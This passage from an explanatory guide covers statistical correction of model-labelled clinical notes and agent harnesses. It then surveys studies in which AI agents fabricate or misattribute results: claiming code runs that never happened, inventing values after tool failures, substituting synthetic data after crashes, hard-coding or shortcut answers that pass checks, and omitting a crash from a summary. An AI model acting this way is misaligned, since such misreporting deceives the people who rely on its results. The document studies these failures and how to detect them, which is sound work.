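In the trial, this is (0.15 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.12 / 0.92, or about 13%, which is 52 of the 400 notes. To check this, 95% of 52 is about 50 real rashes, and 3% of the other 348 notes is about 10 false alarms, which together make 60. With the labels in two files, the calculation is short:

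```python
import pandas as pd

labels = pd.read_csv("labels.csv")      # the model's labels for 400 notes
check = pd.read_csv("hand_labels.csv")  # both sets of labels for 120 notes

flagged = (labels["model"] == "yes").mean()
sens = (check.loc[check["clinician"] == "yes", "model"] == "yes").mean()
spec = (check.loc[check["clinician"] == "no", "model"] == "no").mean()
print(round((flagged + spec - 1) / (sens + spec - 1), 3))
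```

The code prints 0.13. The model labelled roughly 97% of the notes correctly, but the raw count of 60 was still too high by eight. Many more notes had no rash than had one, so the model added more false rashes than it missed real ones. With these error rates, the raw count is too high whenever the true rate is below 37.5% and too low above that.

False alarms matter more when the event is rarer, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for online content. If only 4 of the 400 notes reported a rash, the model would probably flag all 4, along with about 12 others. The review *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* cites a study with similar error rates (95% sensitivity and 94% specificity) in which only about 15% of the flags were correct. These figures imply that roughly 1% of the hospital encounters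 in that study involved the event.

The correction fails when the model flags almost nothing. If it flagged fewer than 12 of the 400 notes, the formula would give a negative rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an automated judge with a sensitivity of about 20% flagged no errors, so reweighting could not recover the true number.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

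The 95% sensitivity and 97% specificity are estimates. If the true specificity were 95%, the corrected count would be 44 notes, and at 99% it would be 60. Sensitivity matters less here, since values of 90% and 100% would give 55 and 49 notes.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate, which includes all three sources of uncertainty. Here *p* is the flagged share among *n* notes, and the clinician has labelled *m*₁ notes with the event and *m*₀ without it:

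variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁] / (sens + spec − 1)².

If the investigator knew the two error rates exactly, only the first term would remain, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 9.2% to 16.8%. This treats the 400 notes as a sample from a larger number of similar ones. With error rates estimated from 120 notes, the interval widens to 7.9%–18.2%. Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, which gives 7.4%–19.1%. The specificity term is more than five times as large as the sensitivity term, so extra notes without a rash would narrow the interval most. The formula gives a best mix of about five notes without a rash for each note with one, close to the mix in a random sample.

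The clinician's 120 labels alone would give a rate of 16.7%, with an interval from 10.0% to 23.3%, so the model's labels improve the estimate only modestly. Another method starts with the clinician's rate, adds the share of the 400 notes that the model flagged, and subtracts the share it flagged among the 120. The model flagged 15% of the 400 and 22 of the 120, or 18.3%, which gives 16.7 + 15.0 − 18.3, or about 13.3%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a refined version of this method more stable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the model's labels are poor. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and if that were 0.3 instead of 0.92, the division would magnify any error about three times as much. But the shift method needs a hand-labelled sample that represents the notes in question, while the Rogan–Gladen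 correction still works if rashes are more common in one group of notes than the other, provided the model's error rates are the same in both.

That condition can easily fail when the investigator compares the two arms. Suppose 13% of notes in each arm report a rash, but the drug dries the skin, so the drug arm's notes discuss skin more often and the model's specificity in that arm is 93%. If she assumes a specificity of 97% in both arms, the drug arm's corrected rate is 16.8%, and the drug appears to cause rashes. Fiedler found a real case while comparing two language models' answers to biology questions. For one of the judges, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A correction that assumed equal error rates favoured the wrong model with high confidence. The investigator should hand-label notes from both arms and calculate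 the error rates separately.

Several notes from one patient are not independent evidence, and the formula above does not account for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a similar problem when it used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made a similar point. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To estimate the uncertainty in the corrected rates across 65,704 pairs, the study repeated the calculation 10,000 times. Each time, it drew new values for the two error rates and a new random sample of whole papers, which kept pairs from the same paper together. In the trial, the investigator would sample whole patients, keeping each patient's notes together.

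### Letting an agent divide the text itself

In the mixed route above, a person decides how to divide the text and what to ask about each piece. A recursive language model (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025, *Recursive Language Models*) makes these decisions during the run. It stores the long text in a Python variable instead of the model's context. The main model starts with only the question, the length of the text, a short sample and instructions for accessing the rest. It writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a model on each piece in a loop, and stores the replies in other variables. The main model then receives a shortened version of what the code prints, and writes more code until it has an answer.

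The model calls matter most when the answer depends on every entry. On questions from the counting benchmark Oolong, each with about 131,000 tokens of text, GPT-5 scored 44.0 when it read the text directly, 36.0 with the Python session but no model calls, and 56.0 with calls to GPT-5 mini. Zhang and colleagues also wrote questions that require comparing every pair of entries, on which the scores were 0.1, 43.9 and 58.0, in the same order. In runs by another model, Qwen3-Coder, they saw it label the entries line by line through model calls and use keywords instead when it had no such calls.

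Letting calls make further calls did not always help. It lowered Qwen3-Coder's Oolong score from 48.0 to 26.0, largely because of syntax errors in the model's code.

A recursive agent harness gives each piece of text to a complete agent, with its own context, files and ability to run code. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026), the parent agent writes a script that starts many such agents in parallel, each with one or more entries. The agents write their results to files, and the script combines the results. Each agent can search its text for keywords, read it, or do both and compare.

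Lumer and colleagues tested this on 199 Oolong questions, with texts from about 1,000 to 4 million tokens, and compared it with scores that Cao and colleagues had measured. GPT-5 was the main model throughout:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Full text in context | 59.22% |
| Recursive language model | 64.38% |
| Coding agent | 71.75% |
| Recursive agent harness | 81.36% |

For texts above 200,000 tokens, the "full text" method read overlapping sections and combined the answers, because the whole text would not fit. It cost $1.42 per question, against $0.19 for the coding agent. The harness scored 89.77% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the coding agent has no score with that model for comparison.

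The coding agent relied on patterns and still did better than the recursive language model, so calling a model on each piece is not enough for a good score. Lumer and colleagues attribute the recursive model's lower score to its lack of files and code execution, but Zhang and colleagues designed it to run code in a Python session. Cao and colleagues used its original settings, which send the pieces to GPT-5 mini, and that smaller model may explain some of the gap.

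The harness scored 9.6 points higher than the coding agent, with a confidence interval from 4.2 to 14.8. Its accuracy was above 90% on texts of up to 16,000 tokens but only 53% at a million, with about 15 questions at each length. It scored 69% on questions with numerical answers, where Oolong gives partial credit for near misses. Lumer and colleagues did not measure its cost. They report that the parent agent sometimes answered without starting other agents, but elsewhere they write that it always started them.

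An agent can also check its own labels before it counts them. In *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning*, Mitra and Ulukus (2026) had GPT-5 mini save a list of candidate events to a file. A new call to the same model, without the earlier conversation, corrected the list, and another counted the events again. On Oolong's game transcripts, accuracy rose from 14% for a single run to 38%, while the cost per question rose from $0.14 to $0.44. The paper did not compare this method with an ordinary recursive model or with a single run on the same budget, so the gain may come partly from the extra computation.

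A recursive system would be convenient for getting a first rash count, but the agent writes new instructions on each run and may define a rash differently the next time. In a recursive language model, the labels may also be lost when the Python session ends. If the number is going into a report, the investigator should have the agent save its labels and prompt, then keep the prompt fixed and follow the five steps above.

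### A procedure for choosing

The questions below lead to a route. They work for most requests about data, in this order:

1. **Does the answer depend on every item?** If it depends on one or two, such as the date of a patient's first dose, the agent can search for the passage, read it and quote it with its location. Otherwise, continue.
2. **Is the operation exact?** Counting, adding, averaging and sorting each have one right result, so code should do them. If the request is for something like a summary of patients' complaints, the model can write it from its reading, but any number in it needs a count of its own.
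3. **Does each item need reading first?** If the values are already in clean columns, use the code route. If they are in sentences, use the mixed route.
4. **Will anyone rely on the answer or check it?** If so, keep the route from step 3 and save what it produced. If not, and the data is short enough for the model to read reliably, the direct route will do.

Before a meeting, the investigator wants to know how many of that morning's 15 notes mention tiredness. The answer depends on every note, the count is exact and the notes need reading, so the first three questions lead to the mixed route. But nobody will use the number after the meeting, and she could read the 15 short notes herself if it looked odd, so she can ask the model directly.

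Suppose a researcher needs the average blood pressure in each trial arm for a journal article, based on 40,000 home measurements. The agent should write a program to calculate it, even if all the measurements would fit in its context. Each measurement is already recorded as a number and labelled by trial arm, so the calculation requires no interpretation, and other researchers will want to check the result.

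The rash rate is for the trial's safety board, and people will act on it. It depends on every note and needs both reading and an exact count, so she takes the mixed route and reports about 13%, with an interval from 7% to 19%. If the board also asks which patients had a rash, a clinician will have to read the 60 flagged notes, and will probably still miss two or three rashes in the 340 notes that the model did not flag.

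## Numbers in reports that no computation supports

The safety board reads the model's report but doesn't watch the agent count rashes. If the program printed 0.13, the model will almost certainly write "about 13%", but it could write the same words if the program had never run.

Unsupported numbers get into reports in at least three ways. These invented sentences about the drug trial show how each one looks:

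| Sentence in the report | What happened |
|---|---|
| "I ran the script, and 13% of the notes reported a rash." | The agent wrote the script, but nothing ran it. |
| "Patient 57's latest haemoglobin was 13.2 g/dL." | The laboratory system returned "[REDACTED]" instead of a value. |
| "On placebo, 45% of patients responded." | 45% is the response rate in the drug arm. |

The investigator can't detect these errors from the sentences alone. She has to check whether the claimed run took place, what the laboratory system returned for the haemoglobin value, and which result the placebo rate came from.

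### Claiming a run that never happened

A chatbot that cannot run code may still report output from it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations about Python from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that had no tools. One user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a script and then a block headed "Output" with two combinations. Both add up to 389, but one includes a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which was on the user's list. Users expected the chatbot to run code in 84 conversations, and it explicitly corrected them in only about 36% of them.

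In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model also claimed to have run code. O'Brien and colleagues quote the finding that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and justifies them at length when a user objects.

A model with tools can still report a result without using them. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) gave 13 models simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools, and counted a run as fabricated if the model received no tool output but still reported a result or action that required a tool. The fabricated share of all runs was 0.0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These rates come from an experiment in which the test harness tried to change one detail of the first tool call, such as the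 city. That change could not have caused the false reports, because no tool output reached the model in those runs.

The cause was largely how the harness read the model's text. A model was supposed to write an action, such as a request for the weather in Mumbai, and wait for the result, but many models wrote the action and a line beginning "Final Answer:" together. The harness prioritized the final answer and ended the run without carrying out the action, so the user received a temperature the model had generated without looking it up. Of the 469 proprietary-model runs with no tool call, 462 followed this pattern.

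The same model can behave quite differently in another harness. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness, but in 93.5% when it could make structured tool calls. Gurram also suggests stopping the model's output after each action, or rejecting a final answer that follows an action the harness hasn't run. The models are old, so the mechanism is more useful than the rates. The rates are also too low, because the rule for detecting fabrication missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

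Ordinary scoring can miss numbers that no computation supports. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tools in 94% of the normal runs that Gurram could check, yet it scored 63.4% on a test that looked for words from a reference text in the answer. When the test compared the answer with the tool calls and their correct results, the score fell to 5.6%.

More recent agents also make false claims, often about how much work they did. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents the same 15 open research problems. Each agent had to run experiments and submit a paper on each problem, with its code and logs. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, found false claims of completed work in 68 of the 135 submissions. The counts for six of the agents, out of 15 papers each, were 12 for Kimi K3, 11 for Claude Opus 5, 9 for Claude Fable 5, 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1 for GPT-6 Astra, which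 was judging its own work.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the judge's explanations. One paper described 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repetitions, but the agent had run nine. A faulty check can also lead an agent to overstate its work, as Lee and colleagues found in one of Claude Fable 5's runs. The agent planned eight experiments, four at each of two settings, but its launch script left out the four at one setting. The agent then based its completeness check on the script's list instead of the original plan, and the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

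*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a session in which Claude Fable 5 presented accurate tables from an experiment's result files and, in the same tone, made three claims about the paper that nothing supported. This is only one case, but it shows why a reader who has checked the tables in a reply still needs to check the text around them.

### Inventing a value after a tool fails

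Sometimes the tool runs but returns nothing usable. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 test cases of this kind for *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. Each requires an exact value from a fictional system, such as a bank balance or a patient's haemoglobin. The harness makes the model call a tool that always fails.

In one example, a tool returns the status "ok" but an account balance of "#Zx!!". An honest reply would say that the balance was unreadable. A dishonest reply might invent a balance of $4,182.30, present "#Zx!!" as the balance, or falsely claim that the model has no access to account balances.

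The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions to base its answer on the value from the tool. Sethi and colleagues limited the analysis to the 688 cases in which the question fell within the tool's stated purpose. Overall, 14.10% of replies were dishonest, but the rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
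| A corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| An out-of-date or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the required field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response that was cut off | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

Each row covers 86 cases. The model was never dishonest when the tool reported an error, but it was dishonest in an average of 18.8% of cases across the six kinds of failure with the status "ok".

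The definition of a dishonest reply includes repeating "[REDACTED]" as the answer, which would do little harm because few readers would take it for a measurement. But an invented or outdated value looks normal, and so does a zero the model reports in place of missing data. If the agent's search for rashes returned an empty table because the connection had failed, the safety board might read that there were no rashes.

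The harness can prevent many of these cases by turning unusable results into errors before the model sees them. For a tool that should return a number, a few lines are enough:

```python
import math

def checked(reply):
    value = (reply.get("data") or {}).get("value")
    if isinstance(value, (int, float)) and math.isfinite(value):
        return {"status": "ok", "value": value}
    return {"status": "error", "message": "No usable number returned"}
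```

This catches redacted, corrupted, empty and missing values. An old reading would still pass, so the harness should also check the date. Sethi and colleagues propose this kind of conversion as future work. Their results suggest it would help, since the model reported errors honestly once the tool labelled them as errors.

Sethi and colleagues tested an instruction that required the model to write either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. Dishonest replies fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 cases improving and one getting worse. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, reduced the rate only to 6.54%. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined had a standard prompt that covered tool failure. Adding the status line to CrewAI's prompt cut that framework's rate from 28.29% to 6.09%.

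A harness can read the status line and hold back any answer marked "FAILED". It should also hold back answers with no status line, because 46% to 49% of them contained fabrications. But every test case was a failure, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would mark a good value as failed.

An explicit error message may not keep an agent from fabricating results when it has a longer task to finish. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten machine-learning projects. In eight, the agent reported results from synthetic or placeholder data. It often used such data after a program crashed or a software package was missing, even when its instructions forbade fabrication.

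The Gemini model in the tool-failure tests was honest about explicit errors, but it only had to answer one question, while this agent had to produce a complete set of results. The models also differ, so the comparison can't show why they behaved differently. Still, a harness that accepts "the experiment failed" as a finished result at least lets the agent stop without making up numbers.

A human reviewer caught one of the invented results because the paper reported a score of 0.65 for a method that chose at random, which should have scored about 0.5. If the agent had made up 0.51, the reviewer would have needed the code or the logs to notice.

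### Attaching a real value to the wrong result

The agents in *Into the Unknown* were told from the start that every number in their papers had to match an entry in their logs. Even so, only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5. A paper failed the check if it failed any one criterion. The judge found mismatches between paper and code in 90 submissions and numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85. It found only two with hard-coded results, which the agent had typed into a program and presented as computed.

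To see where the unsupported numbers came from, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. After they removed settings and other numbers that weren't results, 211 remained. They traced 158 to a matching result. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and 6 did not appear at all. Adjusted for the way they drew the sample, about four in five unsupported numbers were in the files but in the wrong place. These are some of their examples:

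| What the paper reported | What the agent's files contained |
|---|---|
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the new method | 0.99920 for the baseline method |
| An error of 0.045 for the new method | 0.0453, a standard deviation from a different run |
| An error of 0.144 for the control | 0.1437 for a different version of the method |
| An average error over three runs | The error from one run, or a different measure of error |
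| An overhead factor of 1.57 | 1.57 seconds in a timing log |

The six missing numbers weren't necessarily inventions. Some came from earlier publications, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

But some of the 47 may have been invented. An overhead factor is unlikely to have come from a line about timing, so the match on 1.57 could be a coincidence, which is common in large collections of files. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed reported values by seven units in the last digit, 88% of the resulting wrong values still matched something in the files. An invented number would usually match something too, so the four-in-five figure alone can't rule out invention. The case for misattribution is stronger for a value like 0.9992, which matches to four digits and belongs to a closely related result.

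The same coincidences make searching the files for a reported value a poor check. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files but never as the result the paper described. Between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed a simple search. In the drug trial, a search for 45% would find the drug arm's response rate, so the false sentence about placebo would pass.

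An agent can also report a wrong number because one detail of its first tool call was wrong. Gurram took tasks that the models normally solved and had the harness change one detail of that call, such as the city from London to Manchester. The tool then returned a real value for the wrong city. Of the 277 tasks where the changed call ran without an error, 186 (67%) ended with a wrong answer. It was rare for an agent to notice the change and repeat the call with the right detail.

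### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program, which they call a claim-to-evidence checker, to test whether a number belongs to the result that the paper describes. It uses no language model and works as follows:

1. It extracts each number from the paper with the words around it. For a number in a table, it takes the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It collects the numbers in the agent's result files, along with their labels and file names. It leaves out the agent's code and prose, since typing a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.
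3. It finds the entries that round to the reported number and scores how well their words match the words in the paper.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
5. It certifies the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of all ten alternatives.

The score for a match is

score = shared words / √(words in either text × words in the paper's text).

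Suppose the trial's result file labels the value 0.45 with the words "results", "response", "rate" and "drug". A sentence about the drug arm has 20 different words, including "response", "rate" and "drug". The label and the sentence share three words and contain 21 different words between them, so the score is 3/√(21 × 20), or 0.146, and the checker certifies the number. If the sentence said "placebo" instead of "drug", the two texts would share two words out of 22. The score would be 0.095, and the checker would not certify the number.

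However, the checker can miss swapped figures. A sentence comparing the two arms contains both "drug" and "placebo". If it gives the drug arm's 45% as the placebo rate, the score is still 0.146 because the formula ignores word order. A person would still need to check which arm each figure refers to.

In the labelled sample, the checker certified 85 numbers, and the annotators had traced 78 of them, or 92%, with a confidence interval from 84% to 97%. It would certify only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper from the benchmark. (The sample deliberately included more certified numbers than usual.)

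A number without a certificate is often correct. In papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues held out for the final test, annotators traced 19 of the 31 numbers that the checker had not certified. Some came from sentences with several figures, where the other words lowered the score. The investigator should therefore treat a missing certificate only as a reason to look at the number.

A language model can cover more of the paper than the checker but misses more misattributions. Given the same evidence as the annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised about 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted 7. Among numbers not used in tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. An investigator could accept the numbers that both methods accept and spend her time on the rest, although the problem of swapped labels remains.

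The checker also showed large differences between agents. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers (only four papers were available for this test), 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's. The judge had rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it had only two or three criteria per paper for tracing numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 5.5 reported its main results correctly but was less careful with the others, though they have not confirmed this.

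One recommendation is for agents to insert values from result files instead of retyping them, which would prevent many errors in reported numbers. The report will still be wrong if the program that inserts the values reads the wrong entry.

### Why estimates of fabrication differ

Chen and colleagues report fabricated or invalid results in eight of ten projects, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked at individual numbers and found that most in their sample had support. They conclude that misattribution is much more common than invention, since it accounted for four in five of the unsupported numbers.

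The two studies would also treat some fake results differently. If an agent writes a program that generates fake results and saves them to a file, the numbers in its paper will match that file. Chen and colleagues would count those results as fabricated, but the claim-to-evidence checker could certify every one. A certificate shows only that a number matches a record, so someone still has to read the code to find out whether the record came from a real experiment.

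The judge in *Into the Unknown* checked for hard-coded results and found them in two of 135 submissions. This suggests that recent agents invent whole results less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but the tasks, harnesses and judges differed. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated research system and reports that an integrity audit flagged 39 of 140 reviewed papers. This rate of 28% falls between the other two, and the problems were concentrated among the weakest papers.

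The number of submissions that pass also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the *Into the Unknown* submissions, it passed 12 on integrity, while the original judge had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest problems in OpenAI's agents and the most in the open-weight ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not determine which judge was closer to a human expert.

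A verdict on a whole paper can also be the same whether it contains one bad number or fifty. For a safety board, a list of the numbers that failed would be more useful than a single grade, because a wrong rash rate matters far more than a wrong running time. Hui Chen and Bryan Hooi, who both worked on MLR-Bench, have since developed FabScore with colleagues to evaluate fabrications in more detail. *ScientistCrew* (2026), a system of agents that write and check papers, cites both FabScore and the study of misattributed numbers.

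## Code that runs and still gives the wrong answer

A silent error is a mistake in code that runs without an error message. It can produce a number that matches the agent's logs exactly and is still wrong, like the 23 percentage points that one changed line produced in the drug trial. Tracing a number to its source can expose fabrication or misattribution, but it would not reveal a silent error.

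Silent errors are common even among agents that check their own work. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which such an agent, DS-STAR, scored zero on a data-analysis task. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking result and reported no failure. In *Trusting your LLM*, Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) let several models run code on US census survey data. The models still got 8% to 25% of the descriptive estimates wrong, and did worse when variables were badly labelled.

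### Six silent errors and how they look in the output

A join combines two tables by matching a column they share. Suppose the investigator wants to add laboratory results to the trial data:

```python
trial = trial.merge(labs, on="patient")
```

By default, this keeps only the patients who appear in both tables. If the 12 dropouts have no laboratory results, they disappear, and the program prints 0.23 again. The only sign of the error is a total of 108 patients instead of 120, and the investigator will see that only if the program prints it. Adding `how="left"` keeps all 120. People make this mistake too. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a human-written reference query whose join dropped every city without a certain type of school, although the question also asked about those cities.

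A join can also add rows. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a program that read files of hourly geomagnetic measurements with no header row. The program treated the first measurements as column names, and the join that followed made the table 260 times too long. Python raised no error, but a monitor that compared row counts before and after each step caught the problem.

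Missing values cause trouble when a dataset records them as ordinary numbers:

```python
print(trial["age"].mean())
```

If three of the 120 patients have an unknown age recorded as 999, and the others average 60, this prints about 83, which a reader would probably question. If the code for an unknown age is 99, it prints about 61, which looks fine. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found a similar problem in a survey that recorded "no answer" to an income question as 999,996. The published study did not document how its authors handled this code, so agents trying to reproduce the study had to guess. That choice and three other undocumented ones changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents between runs.

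In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), a small model, Ministral 3 14B, labelled some missing incomes "1" instead of "-1". Its scripts ran without warnings, and the researchers found the error only when they compared the data with a correct version cell by cell.

Wrong units can be just as hard to see:

```python
labs["anaemic"] = labs["haemoglobin"] < 12
```

The anaemia cutoff is in grams of haemoglobin per decilitre. If one hospital reports grams per litre, a patient with a level of 11.0 will appear as 110, and the program will find no anaemia at that hospital. The overall rate will be too low but still plausible. A table of anaemia rates by hospital would show a suspicious zero for that hospital.

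Text that looks like a number and dates with the day first cause similar errors. In *Data Analysis in the Wild*, Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026) tested agents on large government datasets. For an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.2% of wrong answers came from faulty conversions of this kind, and 32.4% came from selecting the wrong rows, for example by adding together the rows for men, women and "total".

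A cohort is the group of patients included in an analysis, and a single character can change it:

```python
adults = patients[patients["age"] > 18]
```

If the protocol includes patients aged 18 or older, the filter `age > 18` leaves out the 18-year-olds. The cohort is then slightly too small, but the estimates may hardly change. The agent's explanation may not reveal the error either. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that says it excluded certain accounts when its query includes them.

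An agent may also type in a constant that the program should calculate:

```python
placebo_rate = 0.30
print(round(rates["drug"] - placebo_rate, 3))
```

This code prints the correct answer, 0.15. But if the investigator later corrects a placebo patient's response, the placebo rate will stay at 0.30 because it is hard-coded. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) used a language model to look for such constants in agents' reproductions of social-science studies. The model classed 293 runs as clean and 42 as not clean.

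In *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, Linghu and Wang (2026) asked coding agents to write programs that solve equations numerically. In many of the tasks, an agent could work out the exact solution from the data it received. A Codex agent running GPT-5.2 passed 80% of 1,450 runs, but in about one in ten of those passes, the program returned the exact solution without solving the equation numerically. When the origin of an answer was unclear, Linghu and Wang reran the program on changed data to see whether the answer stayed the same, as a typed-in answer would.

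Finally, a program may substitute placeholder data when it can't load a file:

```python
try:
    trial = pd.read_csv("trial.csv")
except FileNotFoundError:
    trial = make_test_data(patients=120)
```

The output has the right number of patients and a plausible difference between the arms, but it describes patients who don't exist. Without the `try` and `except` lines, the program would stop with an error, which is what the investigator needs. *GenoMAS* (2025) describes an agent that could not read the clinical fields in a dataset on atherosclerosis. The agent labeled a random 40% of the samples as having the disease and made up ages between 40 and 80. The table passed an automatic check of label balance, and the system saved it as usable. The agent had noted in the log that the data was synthetic, so a person who read the log could have caught the problem.

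*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes Earth-science agents whose developers found made-up climate averages attributed to real datasets. The developers have since banned synthetic substitutes, and a tool that cannot reach its source must now report a failure and name what is missing.

### Claude on 12 years of eye-clinic data

Wu, Fu and colleagues compared an agent's work with a known correct analysis in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026). They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from a published study of treatment for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The data covers 118,255 visits by 7,802 patients to Moorfields Eye Hospital in London (elsewhere the paper gives 7,802 as the number of eyes). The original researchers had also released their script.

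Wu and colleagues used Claude in three modes: Chat, which is conversational; Code, which writes and runs scripts on the user's computer; and Cowork, which has the most freedom to choose its own approach. They gave each mode three prompts. The first asked only for research questions. The second defined three outcomes and asked Claude to plan and carry out the analysis. The third supplied a detailed plan to follow. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 27 runs. Eighteen of these involved an analysis, and one of those 18 failed completely.

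The survival estimates looked dependable. They came from the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the time until an event even when some patients leave the study before it happens. In all 17 completed runs, the median time for an eye to reach good vision, defined as 70 letters on an eye chart, was 2.03 or 2.04 years, and the estimates for the other two outcomes were just as consistent.

Other results contained silent errors:

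| Result for the first outcome | Reference | Some runs | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes in the cohort | 5,978 | 5,794 | A strict inequality left out eyes at the boundary |
| Hazard ratio for starting vision | 1.434 | 1.075 | The model used steps of one letter instead of five |
| Hazard ratio for starting vision | 1.434 | 1.219 to 1.329 | The model included the number of injections |
| Concordance | 0.749 | 0.867 | The program split the follow-up into too many rows |

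The reference hazard ratio means that eyes that started with five more letters reached good vision at a rate about 43% higher. The value of 1.075 is consistent with this, since 1.075 to the power of 5 is about 1.44, but a clinician who expects five-letter steps would conclude that starting vision hardly matters. Concordance measures how well a model ranks patients by when they will reach the outcome, so the last error made the analysis look better than it was.

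The smaller cohort was missing 3% of the eyes, but its median was almost the same, so a median that looked right was no evidence that the cohort was correct.

A good plan did not guarantee good code. After the second prompt, the two best plans led to the worst results. One script crashed, and Claude described a corrected rerun in its summary without mentioning the crash. The detailed plan in the third prompt included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the model, along with the reason, but Claude still included that number in many runs.

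Only 8 of the 17 narrative summaries were fully satisfactory, while 7 had minor problems and 2 had major errors. One of the 2 claimed that a drug was better at restoring good vision, although the original study had found no such effect. In the other, a coding error had reversed a hazard ratio, and Claude wrote that eyes with better starting vision "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time.

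The study covers one model and one dataset that researchers had already cleaned, so the error rates may not apply elsewhere. It does show that a report can contain both correct survival estimates and serious mistakes.

### Why repeating the analysis is a weak check

When Claude planned the analysis itself, seven of the nine runs (all six in Chat and Code, and one of the three in Cowork) used the same wrong cohort of 5,794 eyes. An investigator who took the most common answer would have chosen the wrong cohort.

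Repeating a run is a good way to catch independent errors. If each run has a 20% chance of getting the boundary wrong, the chance that three independent runs all do so is 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if the error comes from how the model usually reads the prompt, all three runs will tend to make it. In the extreme case, where the runs always err together, the chance of three matching wrong answers is still 20%, and the second and third runs add no information.

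Disagreement between runs is more useful. The two Cowork runs that found 5,978 eyes would have given the investigator a reason to compare the filters with the protocol. Better instructions also helped more than repeating the analysis. With the detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs had the right cohort, according to the paper's results table.

Repeated runs can also all leave out the same step. None of the original runs tested whether the data met the statistical model's assumptions, so comparing the runs could not have revealed a violation. When Wu and colleagues asked for such tests, Claude ran them in 17 of 18 runs.

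### Mistakes that start outside the code

A program can follow its source and still be wrong because the source is incomplete. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, used agents to add test cases to TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through materials in fusion reactors. In the first case, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 implemented a model from a published paper but left out a term for the repair of radiation damage, which releases trapped tritium. That published paper was ambiguous about this term.

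The error made the simulation overestimate the trapped tritium. Automated checks alone did not find it; that took human review and extensive testing. A reviewer who only compared the code with the paper might also have missed it.

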